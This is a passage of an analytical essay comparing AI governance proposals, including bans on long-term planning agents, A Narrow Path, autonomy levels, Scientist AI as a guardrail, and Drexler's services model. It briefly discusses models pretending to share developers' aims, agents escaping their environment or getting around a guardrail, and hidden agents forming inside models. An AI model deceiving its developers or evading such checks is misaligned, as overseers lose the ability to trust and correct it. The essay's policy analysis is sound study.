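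This is a good argument against relying on tests alone. But if a clean test result is no evidence of safety, no test can refute the argument either, and the ban has to rest on a theory of incentives. The deceptive behavior Aguirre mentions gives the theory some support, as do experiments cited by Bengio and colleagues in which language models pretended to share their developers' aims. However, those experiments also show that testers can still detect such behavior in today's models, so the argument depends heavily on what "sufficiently" means.

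A regulator who cannot safely test a finished agent must judge its capability beforehand, from the resources used to build it. This means counting computation, as Aguirre's caps do, although the same amount of computation could also produce a model that does no planning. *Position: AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) instead proposes measuring the extent to which an agent operates on its own. Inspectors could observe this directly, but only once the agent was running, which is too late to enforce a ban on building it. It is also unclear what counts as long-term planning, since a program that makes a new plan every hour could still pursue one aim for a year.

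### Prohibited capabilities and unbounded systems

Andrea Miotti and his co-authors published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. Miotti founded and directs ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The paper assumes that AI could cause human extinction and sets out a plan meant to solve the problem for at least 20 years. The first phase is meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence during that time.

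Four proposed rules serve this purpose. AIs may not improve other AIs, be capable of breaking out of the environment they run in, or be unbounded. Developers must also limit the general intelligence of their systems so that none can reach a superhuman level at general tasks.

A system is bounded, roughly, if its developer can justify in advance a claim about what it will be unable to do. A chess program is easy to bound because it can only produce chess moves. A large language model is much harder to bound because developers discover many of its abilities only after training it. Miotti discussed unbounded systems and the inability to predict AI capabilities precisely on the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI* (2024). Under the plan, a developer could deploy a system only after making a valid safety case for it.

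Miotti applies "bounded" to AI systems, whereas Drexler's services model applies it to tasks with limits on their scope, duration and resources. A general model that translates one document performs a bounded task but may still be an unbounded system. A model that only answers questions is not autonomous, but it can still be unbounded because its full abilities may be unknown.

How severe this rule would be depends on the standard of proof. The rule might block very few systems if regulators accepted a plausible argument about what a model cannot do, but if they required developers to demonstrate it firmly, they might have to keep ordinary general-purpose chatbots off the market along with dangerous systems.

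The ban on AI that improves AI has a similar problem. Engineers already use AI to write software, including the software with which they build the next model, so a literal ban would be expensive. It would also conflict with the services model, in which developing new services is itself a service. A policy brief by ControlAI proposes narrower wording that would prohibit "autonomous self-improvement", together with unauthorized replication and escape from the system's environment. The word "autonomous" leaves room for engineers to use AI as an assistant, but somebody would have to decide how much of the work they must do themselves.

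The brief proposes a way to put these rules into law. A regulator would license the developers of the most advanced systems, set safety standards, and oversee models before, during and after development. Licenses would come in three tiers and apply above certain thresholds of computation. Licensing at the training stage matters for a ban on capabilities because a developer may not know that a model has a forbidden ability until the model exists.

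The second phase of *A Narrow Path* sets up international institutions, with a central body above the national regulators. Its licenses are graduated, but a prohibition that no single company or country could lift overrides them. Aguirre's tiers add requirements as a system gains more of his three properties, and a country could begin to apply most of them alone. Crossing a threshold in a graduated scheme like his mostly brings more scrutiny, and a developer with good enough evidence of safety can continue. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty with a single computation threshold, above which development would come under international rules.

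A central body can change the limit for every country at once, so no country gains by having the most lenient regulator. But every country with advanced chips would have to accept its authority, and a badly set limit would apply everywhere. The plan also relies on national regulators that are independent enough from politicians. One-party states are unlikely to allow this, and one of them, China, is among the countries whose participation matters most.

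Miotti (2026) still favors an international approach, arguing in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Like Tegmark's appeal to national self-interest, this argument can persuade only governments that already believe AI poses that danger.

### Five levels of autonomy

Neither of these proposals gives a practical test of how autonomous a system is. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) does, distinguishing five levels by how much of a program's operation the AI model controls. Its four authors worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software for developers. They define an AI agent as software that can make plans suited to its context in an environment that is not fully predictable.

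| Level | What the model controls | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program proceeds | The whole program |
| Router | Which prepared path the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | How the program uses a prepared function, including the inputs | Which functions the program has |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions to use, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
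| Fully autonomous agent | The creation and execution of new code | Nothing, in the authors' classification |

To assign risks to the levels of autonomy, Mitchell and colleagues collected descriptions of agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They identified 14 values in these descriptions, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and examined how greater autonomy affects each one. Some risks exist at every level because they come from the underlying model. Others grow as people hand over control, and for some values the benefits grow as well.

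Inaccuracy is one risk that grows with autonomy. A simple processor can make a factual error, which a person can check and correct. A router may send a request down the wrong path, but this can be reversed and leaves a record. In a multi-step agent, one error can lead to another, so the final result may mislead people in ways that are difficult to trace. "Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" warns that, at full autonomy, an agent could act on an entirely fictional scenario with nobody able to verify it.

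Their argument about security is more specific. At the first four levels, developers control the code that an agent can use and can block the agent from communicating with outsiders. An agent that creates and runs new code could open a breach that the developers did not foresee. An agent given access to its owner's bank account for shopping could also empty the account. Safety is the paper's main concern among the 14 values, because a series of apparently harmless actions can combine into a harmful one.

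"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that developers should not build agents at the fifth level, full autonomy, but may build semi-autonomous systems over which people keep some control. It accepts AGI on the same condition. It claims that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms.

The paper's own analysis does not fully support this. An appendix lists the complete automation of complex processes and the greatest possible efficiency as benefits of the highest level of autonomy. According to the paper, greater autonomy may also lead to environmental solutions that no person had foreseen. One can reasonably think these benefits are too small to justify the danger, but that is a judgment about how the two balance, and the paper reports no rates of accidents or gains at the different levels.

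The paper defines full autonomy in two ways. In its table of levels, an agent is fully autonomous if the model "creates & executes new code". A coding assistant that writes a ten-line program and runs it to find a fault would meet that definition. Elsewhere, the paper defines full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". Under this definition, the same assistant would be acceptable if it ran its programs in a sealed environment with no access to anything else. The second definition is more sensible, but it makes a system's acceptability depend on how strong its constraints are, and the paper doesn't specify how strong they must be.

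The paper cites a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading toward North America and people found the error by comparing separate warning systems. This example supports human checks on grave decisions, but it does not support drawing the line at models that write code. The scale measures how much freedom a model has inside a program, while the harm also depends on what the program is connected to. A model that only chooses between two prepared paths is a router, the second-lowest level, but it would be catastrophic if one of those paths launched missiles.

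Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to adopt the levels and call for reliable ways to override an agent, policies that preserve human oversight, and methods to verify that an agent stays within its limits. They do not draft a statute. A legislature could use the scale to decide which systems need these safeguards, but it would have to add a measure of the stakes.

### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues share these worries about agents and propose building an alternative. They split agency into three "pillars": intelligence, the ability to acquire and use knowledge; affordances, the actions open to a system; and goal-directedness, a preference for one outcome over another. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances, because he cannot act on the world. They claim that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, so removing any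 one would deal with most risks of losing control.

They credit the researcher David Krueger and Max Tegmark with the frameworks behind this division. The division resembles Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence but leads to a bolder design. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, may be both general and extremely intelligent, but it would have no goals, and its only action would be to estimate how probable an answer is.

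The design has two parts. The first, a **world model**, takes observations and generates theories about what caused them. It does not settle on one theory, but weights each by a standard rule of probability:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

The left side is the probability of a theory given the data, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right measures how well the theory predicts the data. The second favors simple theories, and it halves with every extra bit needed to state the theory. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight.

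The second part, the **inference machine**, receives a question X and a possible answer Y, and returns the probability that Y is true. In principle, it takes the prediction of every theory and averages them by weight:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

The sum covers all theories, which are far too many for any computer to add up. A neural network would therefore learn to approximate the result, and could do so largely from examples that the world model generates.

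Bengio and colleagues separate the world model from the inference machine because describing how a world works can be much easier than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but strong play takes a large neural network. AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from those rules. Similarly, the world model might need relatively little real data, and the inference machine could then train on as many simulated cases as computing power allows.

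The separation is also meant to make the system honest. A language model learns to imitate what people write, including their mistakes and lies. Scientist AI would treat each written sentence as an observation to explain, with possible causes including the truth of the sentence and the writer's motives. It could then estimate whether the sentence is true separately from whether a person would say it.

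For scientific work, the system would suggest experiments likely to distinguish between competing theories, and people would carry them out. This supports the campaigns' claim that research does not need an autonomous researcher. It is more detailed than Aguirre's example of AlphaFold because it covers how to choose what to investigate next. The method selects experiments that reduce uncertainty, but people must still decide which uncertainties are worth reducing.

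#### The guardrail

Bengio and colleagues expect that companies may build agents anyway, so they also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail on those agents. When an agent proposes an action, the world model lists plausible interpretations of the safety rules, and the inference machine estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

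Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, but only one predicts that a new chemical process will cause an explosion. A system that relied only on the other theory would confidently approve the process. Scientist AI would average the two theories' predictions, put the probability of an explosion at about one half, and reject the process.

This is an attractive way to handle ambiguous instructions, but it can fail if the system never finds the right theory. The paper compares the search for theories to finding all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. A searcher who doesn't visit every spot may miss some. The paper suggests starting the system with all existing scientific theories, which helps with known dangers but helps less with a new kind of attack by a powerful agent, for which no scientist has yet written a theory. Estimates of the network's own error would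 not fully solve this either, because they are better suited to correcting details of a known theory than to revealing a missing one.

The guardrail must also be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent could find ways around it. A laboratory would therefore have to develop Scientist AI as fast as its rivals develop agents. The plan is to adapt existing language models to the job first, with weaker assurances, and train the full system from scratch later.

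#### Whether its answers could drive an agent

One objection to Scientist AI is that a user could turn it into an agent by asking it the right questions. The user asks what action would best achieve a goal, has another program carry out the answer, reports what happened, and asks again. Bengio and colleagues describe this loop. Scientist AI would keep no memory between questions, which is one of its main protections against hidden goals, but the loop adds memory from outside the system to pursue a goal the user has chosen.

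To prevent misuse, the Scientist AI paper proposes putting a second copy of the system in front of the first to refuse dangerous questions and withhold dangerous answers. This should work against ordinary customers who reach the system through its owner's computers, but it would not work against somebody who had stolen the model, or a legitimate owner who removed the check. Scientist AI thus reduces the risk that a system develops aims of its own, but leaves much of the risk that people will use it to do harm. The paper concedes that technical measures are not enough, and also calls for security, legislation and international treaties.

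A system without goals can also influence events just by making accurate predictions. If it predicts that a candidate will win an election, publishing the forecast may help her win. Several different forecasts might each come true if published, so the system would in effect choose the outcome. The proposed remedy is to ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. This excludes the forecast's own influence, but people who plan to act on a forecast often need to know what will happen after they read it.

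The remedy can also fail mathematically. The probability of Y given X is the probability of both together divided by the probability of X. If the imagined situation X is impossible given everything the system knows, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, and the system could give any answer, including a harmful one, and still satisfy the rule. Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail reject questions whose premises are impossible or extremely improbable.

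They have a better reply to the worry that a hidden agent might form inside the model. A theory that contained a secret plan would need extra bits to describe it, and each extra bit halves the theory's initial weight. The planning would also use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. This makes a hidden agent less likely, though they say the threat needs more research.

#### Progress and legal treatment

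Scientist AI was a research plan when the paper appeared in February 2025. Researchers had tried the main methods only in single domains, with theories short enough for a network much smaller than those of the leading AI companies. The plan's largest technical claim is that more computation should bring the network closer to the correct probabilities and so make it safer. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit research organization in Montreal, to develop the system.

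If that claim is true, a limit on computation could hold back the safer design along with the dangerous ones. The paper proposes no exemption and contains no draft law. It appeals to the precautionary principle, that people should not run experiments that might end in catastrophe, and presents global coordination as the only way out of the race. It expresses the hope that countries will agree to rules more readily if they can get many of the benefits of AI safely. The paper does not rule out agents forever. One intended use of Scientist AI is to find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, which, according to the paper, people may need as a defense against a rogue one.

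### What the four proposals would allow

The proposals conflict on some systems. Cohen and colleagues would forbid a program that plans investments decades ahead if it were capable enough, even if it could only choose from a fixed list of trades. Mitchell and colleagues would class the same program as a multi-step agent and permit it. The positions could be reversed for a coding assistant that writes and runs a short program, because it plans only minutes ahead but may count as fully autonomous.

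The proposals also differ on Scientist AI. The first and third would allow it because it is not a long-term planning agent and runs no code of its own. But *A Narrow Path* would prohibit a version that was superhuman across general subjects, however passive it was.

| Proposal | Would forbid | Would permit | Leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents | Weaker planners, and systems that do not plan over long periods | How capable is too capable, and how long is long-term |
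| *A Narrow Path* | AI that improves AI, escapes its environment, is unbounded, or reaches superhuman level at general tasks | Narrow or otherwise bounded systems, under license above the computation thresholds | What proof of a bound is enough, and how much AI assistance counts as AI improving AI |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Fully autonomous agents, as a recommendation to developers and policymakers | Semi-autonomous agents, and AGI under some human control | Whether code that runs inside a sealed environment crosses the line, and how to account for the stakes |
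| Bengio and colleagues | No specific system by statute, though they oppose building superintelligent agents before anyone can make them safe | Scientist AI, and narrow agents with limited actions and a guardrail | Who is responsible when a user turns the system into an agent, and whether computation limits should apply to it |

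## The case for bounded services without prohibitions

Most of those proposals aim, by law or persuasion, to keep developers from building some kind of system. A person can share much of the thinking behind them and still prefer a different policy. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, originated the services model and presented it in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) while he was at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued there that AI could reach superintelligent levels as many task-focused services instead of one general agent. In 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, he reviewed the report section by section.

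Drexler called his reframing "additive rather than subtractive". He wanted to add systems of services to the kinds of AI that safety researchers study, and he assumed that their worries about agents were important. He wrote that under the services model, dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge with relative ease, perhaps unavoidably, since services that automate AI research can also help someone who wants to build an agent. He knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents, single systems with broad abilities and goals of their own, would be more valuable or safer than task-focused systems. He did not think inertia or bragging rights justified the extra risk of building such agents, but he thought people would probably build them anyway.

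He expected the dominant threat to come from "misaligned humans", meaning people who are irresponsible, power-hungry or malicious. If he is right, a law against autonomous agents would leave most of the danger in place, because an obedient service that only answers questions may still help someone who wants a weapon. Aguirre concedes that criminals may misuse AI tools. A ban on agents could still be justified by the separate danger they pose, but even if it were perfectly enforced, governments would also need defenses against people who misuse AI.

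### Superintelligent services before superintelligent agents

Drexler argued in his 2019 report that superintelligent agents need not threaten the stability of the world, even if they don't share human values. Many safety researchers worry that the first superintelligent system will be an agent whose opponents have nothing better than human minds. Drexler instead expected automated AI research to produce superintelligent services first, without any agent in charge. As these services improved, agents that rewrite themselves would become easier to build but less useful, and they would most likely appear in a world that already had superintelligent abilities of every kind.

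People could use the interval to prepare. *Book Review*, a Slate Star Codex post about the report, gives examples of what the services might do, such as noticing a rogue agent causing trouble, planning how to get rid of it, and designing weapons to fight it. No rogue agent would yet exist to obstruct this work. When one did appear, it would face defenders with similar abilities and a head start.

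Preparation of this kind has an advantage over a ban because defenses work against an agent no matter who built it, even a government that signed a treaty and then broke it. A ban must hold in every country, because an agent built in violation of it may meet no resistance.

But the conclusion holds only if services arrive far enough ahead of general agents to leave useful time for defense, and someone uses that time. In 2023, Drexler wrote that language models might make general agents more directly accessible than he had thought, which would make a long interval less likely. The report also warns that services could help people develop dangerous agents and could empower bad actors, so attackers would be preparing during the same interval. Whether defenders would use it better is partly a political question.

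### Turning an arms race toward defense

Drexler has worked on that political question since 2024 in the newsletter *AI Prospects*. Its introduction, *Rethinking Our Options*, holds that competition narrows states' choices in the near term, while later AI abilities will widen them. In October 2024 he warned that incoherent AI scenarios are themselves a threat, because strategies for a world of very capable AI need a coherent picture of that world. In May 2025, in *Coercive Cooperation*, he pointed out that people inconsistently assume both that superintelligence could do almost anything and that it could not make defense work.

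*Coercive Cooperation* treats the choice facing two great powers as a game in which each can seek defensive stability or domination. Drexler assigns rough values to the outcomes.

| | B seeks defensive stability | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A seeks defensive stability** | +95 for both | −100 for A, +100 for B |
| **A seeks domination** | +100 for A, −100 for B | Unknown for both, from −100 to +100 |

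Drexler says that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would cooperate, but the payoffs alone don't guarantee it. If B seeks stability, A gains five points by seeking domination instead, and if B seeks domination, A gets the worst possible result by seeking stability. This is close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

Working defenses would change the game, because an attempt at domination could then fail. Suppose that failure costs the attacker 100 points and that the attempt succeeds with probability p. Its expected value is

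100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 100

which exceeds the 95 points from cooperation only if p is above 0.975. A state would have to be more than 97.5 percent sure of winning.

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, which Drexler published the same month, gives good reasons to doubt that any state could be so sure. Even experts disagree about what current AI can do, and new algorithms keep invalidating predictions based on computing power. A rival may know far more than anyone suspects. In 2023 investigators discovered that a Chinese hacking operation, Volt Typhoon, had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. New weapons also tend to perform unpredictably in their first war. A state that believed it was losing might strike first, perhaps with a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse could destroy data centers hundreds of kilometers away. Aguirre also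 expects rivals to attack rather than accept defeat.

Drexler makes the gap between 95 and 100 small because he expects AI to make every country far richer. Suppose total wealth grows a thousandfold and each doubling is worth about the same to a country. A country that holds half of the wealth throughout gets about ten doublings. Raising its share from 50 to 90 percent would add less than one more. This argument is persuasive about wealth but less so about power. Drexler admits that his figures may undervalue the joys of crushing an adversary or reclaiming sacred soil, and governments have often sacrificed a great deal for both.

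The defenses can reassure people only if each side can check that the other's weapons are defensive. Drexler relies on "structured transparency" for this: negotiated arrangements that reveal particular facts and keep the rest secret. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his synthesis of 27 essays, lists tools such as automatic redaction, filters on the questions inspectors may ask, and records that open only with several parties' permission.

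A power that understood all this could press a reluctant rival toward the same outcome, which Drexler calls coercive cooperation. He draws on the distinction between threats and warnings made by Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy. A threat is a promise to punish the other side, who may not believe it because carrying it out would often harm the punisher too. A warning only describes what will follow naturally from the situation. Drexler thinks warnings about the dangers of the race may be more credible and less provocative, though he expects states to keep threats available too.

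For international agreement, he proposes that rivals begin with joint work on verification, safety standards and defensive applications, which would benefit them even if they kept competing. They could later make a "late pivot" to defense, using the expertise and factories that the competition had produced. Analysts could prepare the plans before any leader wanted them. He contrasts this with traditional arms limitation agreements, which seek to "stop the arms race". His proposal would redirect the race and give military contractors and intelligence agencies new work. He also observes that more efficient algorithms undermine strategies that restrict computing power, a problem Aguirre acknowledges with his own caps.

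In *Coercive Cooperation*, the essay on arms races and the synthesis, Drexler neither asks for a pause or prohibition on AI development nor argues against one, so neither side in the debate over prohibition can fairly claim his support. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, describes his approach as "strategic judo", meaning that he wants to shape the situation so that powerful people will pursue good outcomes for their own reasons. Among the questions he says little about, the guide lists which policy work would be especially valuable.

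Drexler's argument does repair a weakness in Tegmark's appeal to national self-interest, which works only on officials who believe that nobody can control AGI. Drexler's argument also applies to officials who expect to control it, because they still cannot count on winning.

He assumes control deliberately. In *AI Options, not ‘Optimism’*, he argues that superintelligence must be steerable "or nothing else matters", so people planning for a good future should assume that powerful AI will help them solve their other problems. This is not a forecast. He is reasoning backward from success, as an engineer does when asking what a working design would require. If a good outcome is impossible without steerable AI, its probability is

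P(good outcome) = P(steerable) × P(good outcome | steerable)

Drexler's method helps raise the chance that things go well once people can steer the technology. But the campaigners want a ban mainly to raise P(steerable), the chance that people can steer it at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a race gives a 50 percent chance of steerable AI and then a 90 percent chance of a good outcome, while a pause makes both chances 80 percent. The race looks better to a planner who considers only the worlds in which control succeeds, but its overall chance of a good outcome is 45 percent, against 64 percent for the pause. Drexler says that people must seek steerability as well as assume it, but his method cannot show whether a pause is the way to get it.

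### Human control as the normal case

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, openly oppose drastic restrictions. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly over decades while people and institutions stayed in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners had to reorganize production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. That would give people time to notice problems and write rules.

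Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world. People decide how much power to give it, and companies have a commercial reason to be careful because a poorly controlled system makes expensive mistakes. Methods of control include monitoring, automatic cut-offs and access limited to what a task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that as machines do more of the work, a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying tasks and supervising the results. This resembles the services model, but Drexler expects superintelligent abilities to arrive as services, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is a useful way to think about the future.

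They object to policies of nonproliferation, which try to limit who can obtain powerful AI. Many people already know how to build models and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. Nonproliferation would also concentrate AI in a few organizations, where a single failure could do great damage. A society that had relied on keeping AI away from criminals would have few defenses once a criminal got it.

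"AI as Normal Technology" favors resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, with protection spread across many institutions. An AI model asked for a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a thief, but a mail filter that checks the sender and the links has a better chance of detecting fraud. The paper still calls for regulation, such as whistleblower protections and requirements to report incidents.

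The historical evidence is good for hospitals and banks, where new software has to fit around existing staff, customers and laws. It is weaker for the laboratories that build AI, because developers can adopt their own tools at once. Terrorists do not have to wait for institutions to adapt either, and society could not recover from some of the harms that the campaigners fear. Narayanan and Kapoor regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as the most speculative of the risks they discuss, and they want policies that would be sensible under several views of the future. Resilience meets that standard, but somebody who puts the chance of extinction at ten percent will reasonably want more.

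### Choosing what to build first

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt take the danger of extinction much more seriously, and they also want to build AI tools. In "AI Tools for Existential Security", published by the research group Forethought in 2025, they propose speeding up the applications that would most help people survive the arrival of advanced AI. These include tools to improve forecasting and judgment, tools to help rivals negotiate and verify agreements, and tools to address particular dangers, such as systems that detect pandemics early.

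General progress in AI would produce many such tools eventually. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that even a small change in timing could be crucial if it put a protective ability ahead of the dangerous one it guards against. Developers could do this by collecting the right training data, adapting existing models to the job, reserving computing power for it and removing obstacles to adoption. Drexler makes the related argument in *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation* that as AI takes over AI development, more projects become feasible and the important question becomes which to build first.

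Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a broader version in 2023 under the name d/acc, which the Foresight Institute later used for its second scenario. He favors technologies that help defenders more than attackers without concentrating power, such as cleaner indoor air, better vaccines and secure software. He doesn't see them as a complete substitute for restrictions. In January 2025 he discussed creating a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two if people needed more time at a critical moment.

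One attraction of all these projects is that a country can begin them alone. A country that improves its vaccines and software becomes safer even if its rivals do nothing, unlike a country that gives up AGI alone.

### Whether the defenses would arrive in time

Supporters of prohibition can reply that the defenses may arrive after the systems that make them necessary. An attacker needs only one working method, but defenders have to anticipate it, manufacture the protection and install it wherever people are vulnerable. *Should we pace AI self improvement*, on the blog Noahpinion, points out that AI can already design viruses not found in nature and that nobody really knows which precautions will be enough.

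Drexler's own expectations strengthen this objection. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he puts the important abilities in a rough order. Provably secure software comes first, and structured transparency follows because it needs software that people can trust. Enormous manufacturing capacity takes longer, and people need it before they can deploy new systems on a large scale. Overwhelming deployment of defensive weapons comes last because it depends on everything before it. He adds that rapid progress could compress the schedule without changing the order. But a dangerous agent that spreads through computer networks does not need new factories, so it could appear well before the defenses are complete.

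A second difficulty is that the defensive services may themselves be hard to control. *AI optimization not options or optimism*, a reply to Drexler on the forum LessWrong, argues that people can confidently control an AI if its domain is narrow enough, but that they increasingly have to treat it as an agent as it becomes more general. A service that could plan a whole country's defense would not be narrow. If the reply is correct, the defenders would have to solve much of the control problem before they could rely on their best defenses.

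The best answer from the advocates of defense is that people can change the order of events. Secure software and disease detection do not require superintelligence, so work on them can begin now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, another Forethought publication, argues that people cannot always leave the coming challenges to future AI systems and should start preparing today. This answer is convincing for protections that existing technology can provide. It is weak for the defensive weapons at the end of Drexler's list, which people can plan early but cannot deploy without the factories.

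Prohibition has its own timing problem, because a treaty takes years to negotiate and needs inspectors whom both sides trust. Inspectors have to check a rival's data centers without learning its secrets, and structured transparency is designed for this sort of task. The tools Drexler wants for defense would therefore also help enforce a ban.

A slowdown could also give the defenders more time. As *Should we pace AI self improvement* notes, the large AI companies now promote the idea of deliberately slowing the development of AI capabilities, and the time gained could go toward precautions such as better security at biological laboratories. Buterin wants an emergency brake for a similar reason. A slowdown answers the objection better than defense alone, provided that people use the time to build defenses and that it does not stop the services they need to build them.

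Strong defenses would still involve prohibitions, though of another kind. Drexler claims that advanced AI can thwart anything if it is "properly positioned". His example is systems that monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone can make a pandemic organism. That amounts to a worldwide ban on making such organisms, enforced at the gene synthesizer instead of at the AI developer. It would leave developers freer than Aguirre's caps would, but it would need extensive surveillance and an authority with the power to act on it. Drexler acknowledges that such a capability suggests dystopian prospects, and he expects any realistic way of governing it to depend on advanced AI as well.

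## What the campaigns took from the report, and what they changed

Drexler and the campaigners all describe a future in which people get the benefits of advanced AI without a dangerous general agent, but only Aguirre is known to have cited Drexler's services model. Similar wording in the other campaigners' work is weak evidence of influence, because Drexler presented the model partly as a description of what AI developers were already doing in 2019. Anyone who watched the same developers could have reached similar ideas independently.

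### Who cites the 2019 report

| Text | Reference to Drexler | Whom or what its authors credit |
|---|---|---|
| "Close the Gates", the earlier versions of Aguirre's essay | In the main text, with a citation of the 2019 report | Dalrymple, and Leahy and Alfour, for similar designs |
| "Keep the Future Human", the March 2025 version | In note 127, as an example of modular AI | Dalrymple and others, for a similar design |
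| *The Hopium Wars* | Unconfirmed | Shane Legg, for the definition of AGI |
| "AI Pathways", by the Foresight Institute | Unconfirmed | Contributors including Aguirre and Vitalik Buterin |
| Statement on Superintelligence | None | Nobody; it has no citations |
| Cohen and colleagues, in *Science* | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| "A Narrow Path" | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Unconfirmed | Research, marketing, surveys and news reports, for their descriptions of agents |
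| Bengio and colleagues | Unconfirmed | David Krueger and Max Tegmark, for the frameworks behind the three pillars of agency |

"Unconfirmed" means that the text may or may not contain a reference. Until someone finds one, any similarity between these texts and the services model can't be treated as borrowing.

Some ideas may have passed between the campaigners themselves, since Bengio and colleagues credit Tegmark. Aguirre, who knew the services model, is listed as a contributor to the tool scenario in "AI Pathways". The Foresight Institute's launch post describes that scenario as a future of controllable systems "with limited agency". Aguirre may have brought Drexler's ideas to the project, but the list of contributors does not show that he did.

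### The reading of note 127

Aguirre proposes composite systems whose parts people can inspect. In note 127, he writes that several researchers have developed this idea of "modular, interpretable AI" in detail, and he cites the services model and the Open Agency Architecture, a design by David Dalrymple and others. He grants that such systems might take more engineering effort than monolithic neural networks trained with massive computation, but he says limits on computation help by making "the safer, more transparent path also the more practical one".

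Aguirre had made a longer version of this argument in the main text of "Close the Gates", where he also named Cognitive Emulation, a model by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour. He said all these authors thought their designs much safer and easier to control than unitary agents, and still capable of transforming the world when the parts worked together. He conceded that the designs might take more work and might be less powerful than a single agent trained by "brute force" on a very wide variety of tasks. He said limits on computation would help by eliminating the unsafe alternatives.

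In the 2025 note, Aguirre kept the first concession and dropped the second. The second was more awkward given the chapter's promise that tools can deliver almost everything people want, but he may have cut it only to shorten the passage for the note.

Drexler made neither concession. He claimed that the services model addresses the problems of general AI "without sacrificing efficiency or generality". He reasoned that a general agent would need everything a full set of services needs, including a way to develop new abilities, and that its builders would also have to fit all of this into a single autonomous system that modifies itself. He saw little reward for that extra work.

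Aguirre borrows Drexler's architecture but sets aside his claim that developers have a commercial reason to build services. Aguirre argues that commercial interest may instead lead them to build the monolithic system, so governments have to prohibit it. The legal limit would supply the incentive that Drexler expected from engineering and the market.

However, Drexler was comparing services with a self-modifying agent that nobody knew how to build, while Aguirre was comparing them with a very large trained network, which several companies already had. A large network could be easier to build than a modular system even if a self-modifying agent would be harder to build than either.

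Aguirre also accepts a little of Drexler's economics. In another note, he observes that companies are already distilling large models into smaller, more specialized ones because large models are expensive to run. Drexler expected this kind of pressure, since optimizing a system for one task tends to reduce the resources it uses. But somebody has to train a large model before a company can distill it, so the pressure that produces specialized tools also gives companies a reason to keep training large general models.

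Aguirre's word "interpretable" needs qualification, because Drexler thought that the inner workings of deep-learning systems might remain opaque and proposed to control them from outside. Developers can limit the information a component receives, the size of its model, and what it retains between tasks, and they can train it on a narrow curriculum. Drexler said these controls can work without insight into how the component represents what it knows. Aguirre also allows some components to be black boxes, but he wants people to be able to read the messages that pass between them, even where machines could communicate more efficiently in another form.

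### Superintelligence and generality

The campaigns want to prohibit superintelligence, while Drexler's 2019 report proposed reaching superintelligent-level abilities through services. The conflict is partly about what the word means. Drexler warned readers not to equate superintelligent-level services with "superintelligence" as people usually imagine it. He objected to the standard definition, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good and describes a single machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Much of what the campaigners fear is such a machine, which Drexler thought nobody needed to build.

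The campaigns still reversed part of Drexler's proposal. He wanted AI services to become superintelligent and, together, to cover an increasingly complete range of tasks. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and makes no exception for a system composed of many services.

Drexler used his favorite example, language translation, to separate great ability from danger. A translation service could draw on a superhuman knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, because understanding a text may require any of these. But it would only turn one text into another and then stop. If it were effectively optimized for quality and efficiency, all its computation would go into the translation. In Drexler's account, the task is bounded, but the service's knowledge may be as broad as the task requires.

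Aguirre draws the boundary according to a system's properties. He allows a composite system to be highly general as long as no single part comes close to AGI. The translator would probably count as narrow under his definitions, because it has a fixed range of tasks. But its developer might struggle to prove that it is narrow if somebody could easily adapt a network with so much knowledge to other work.

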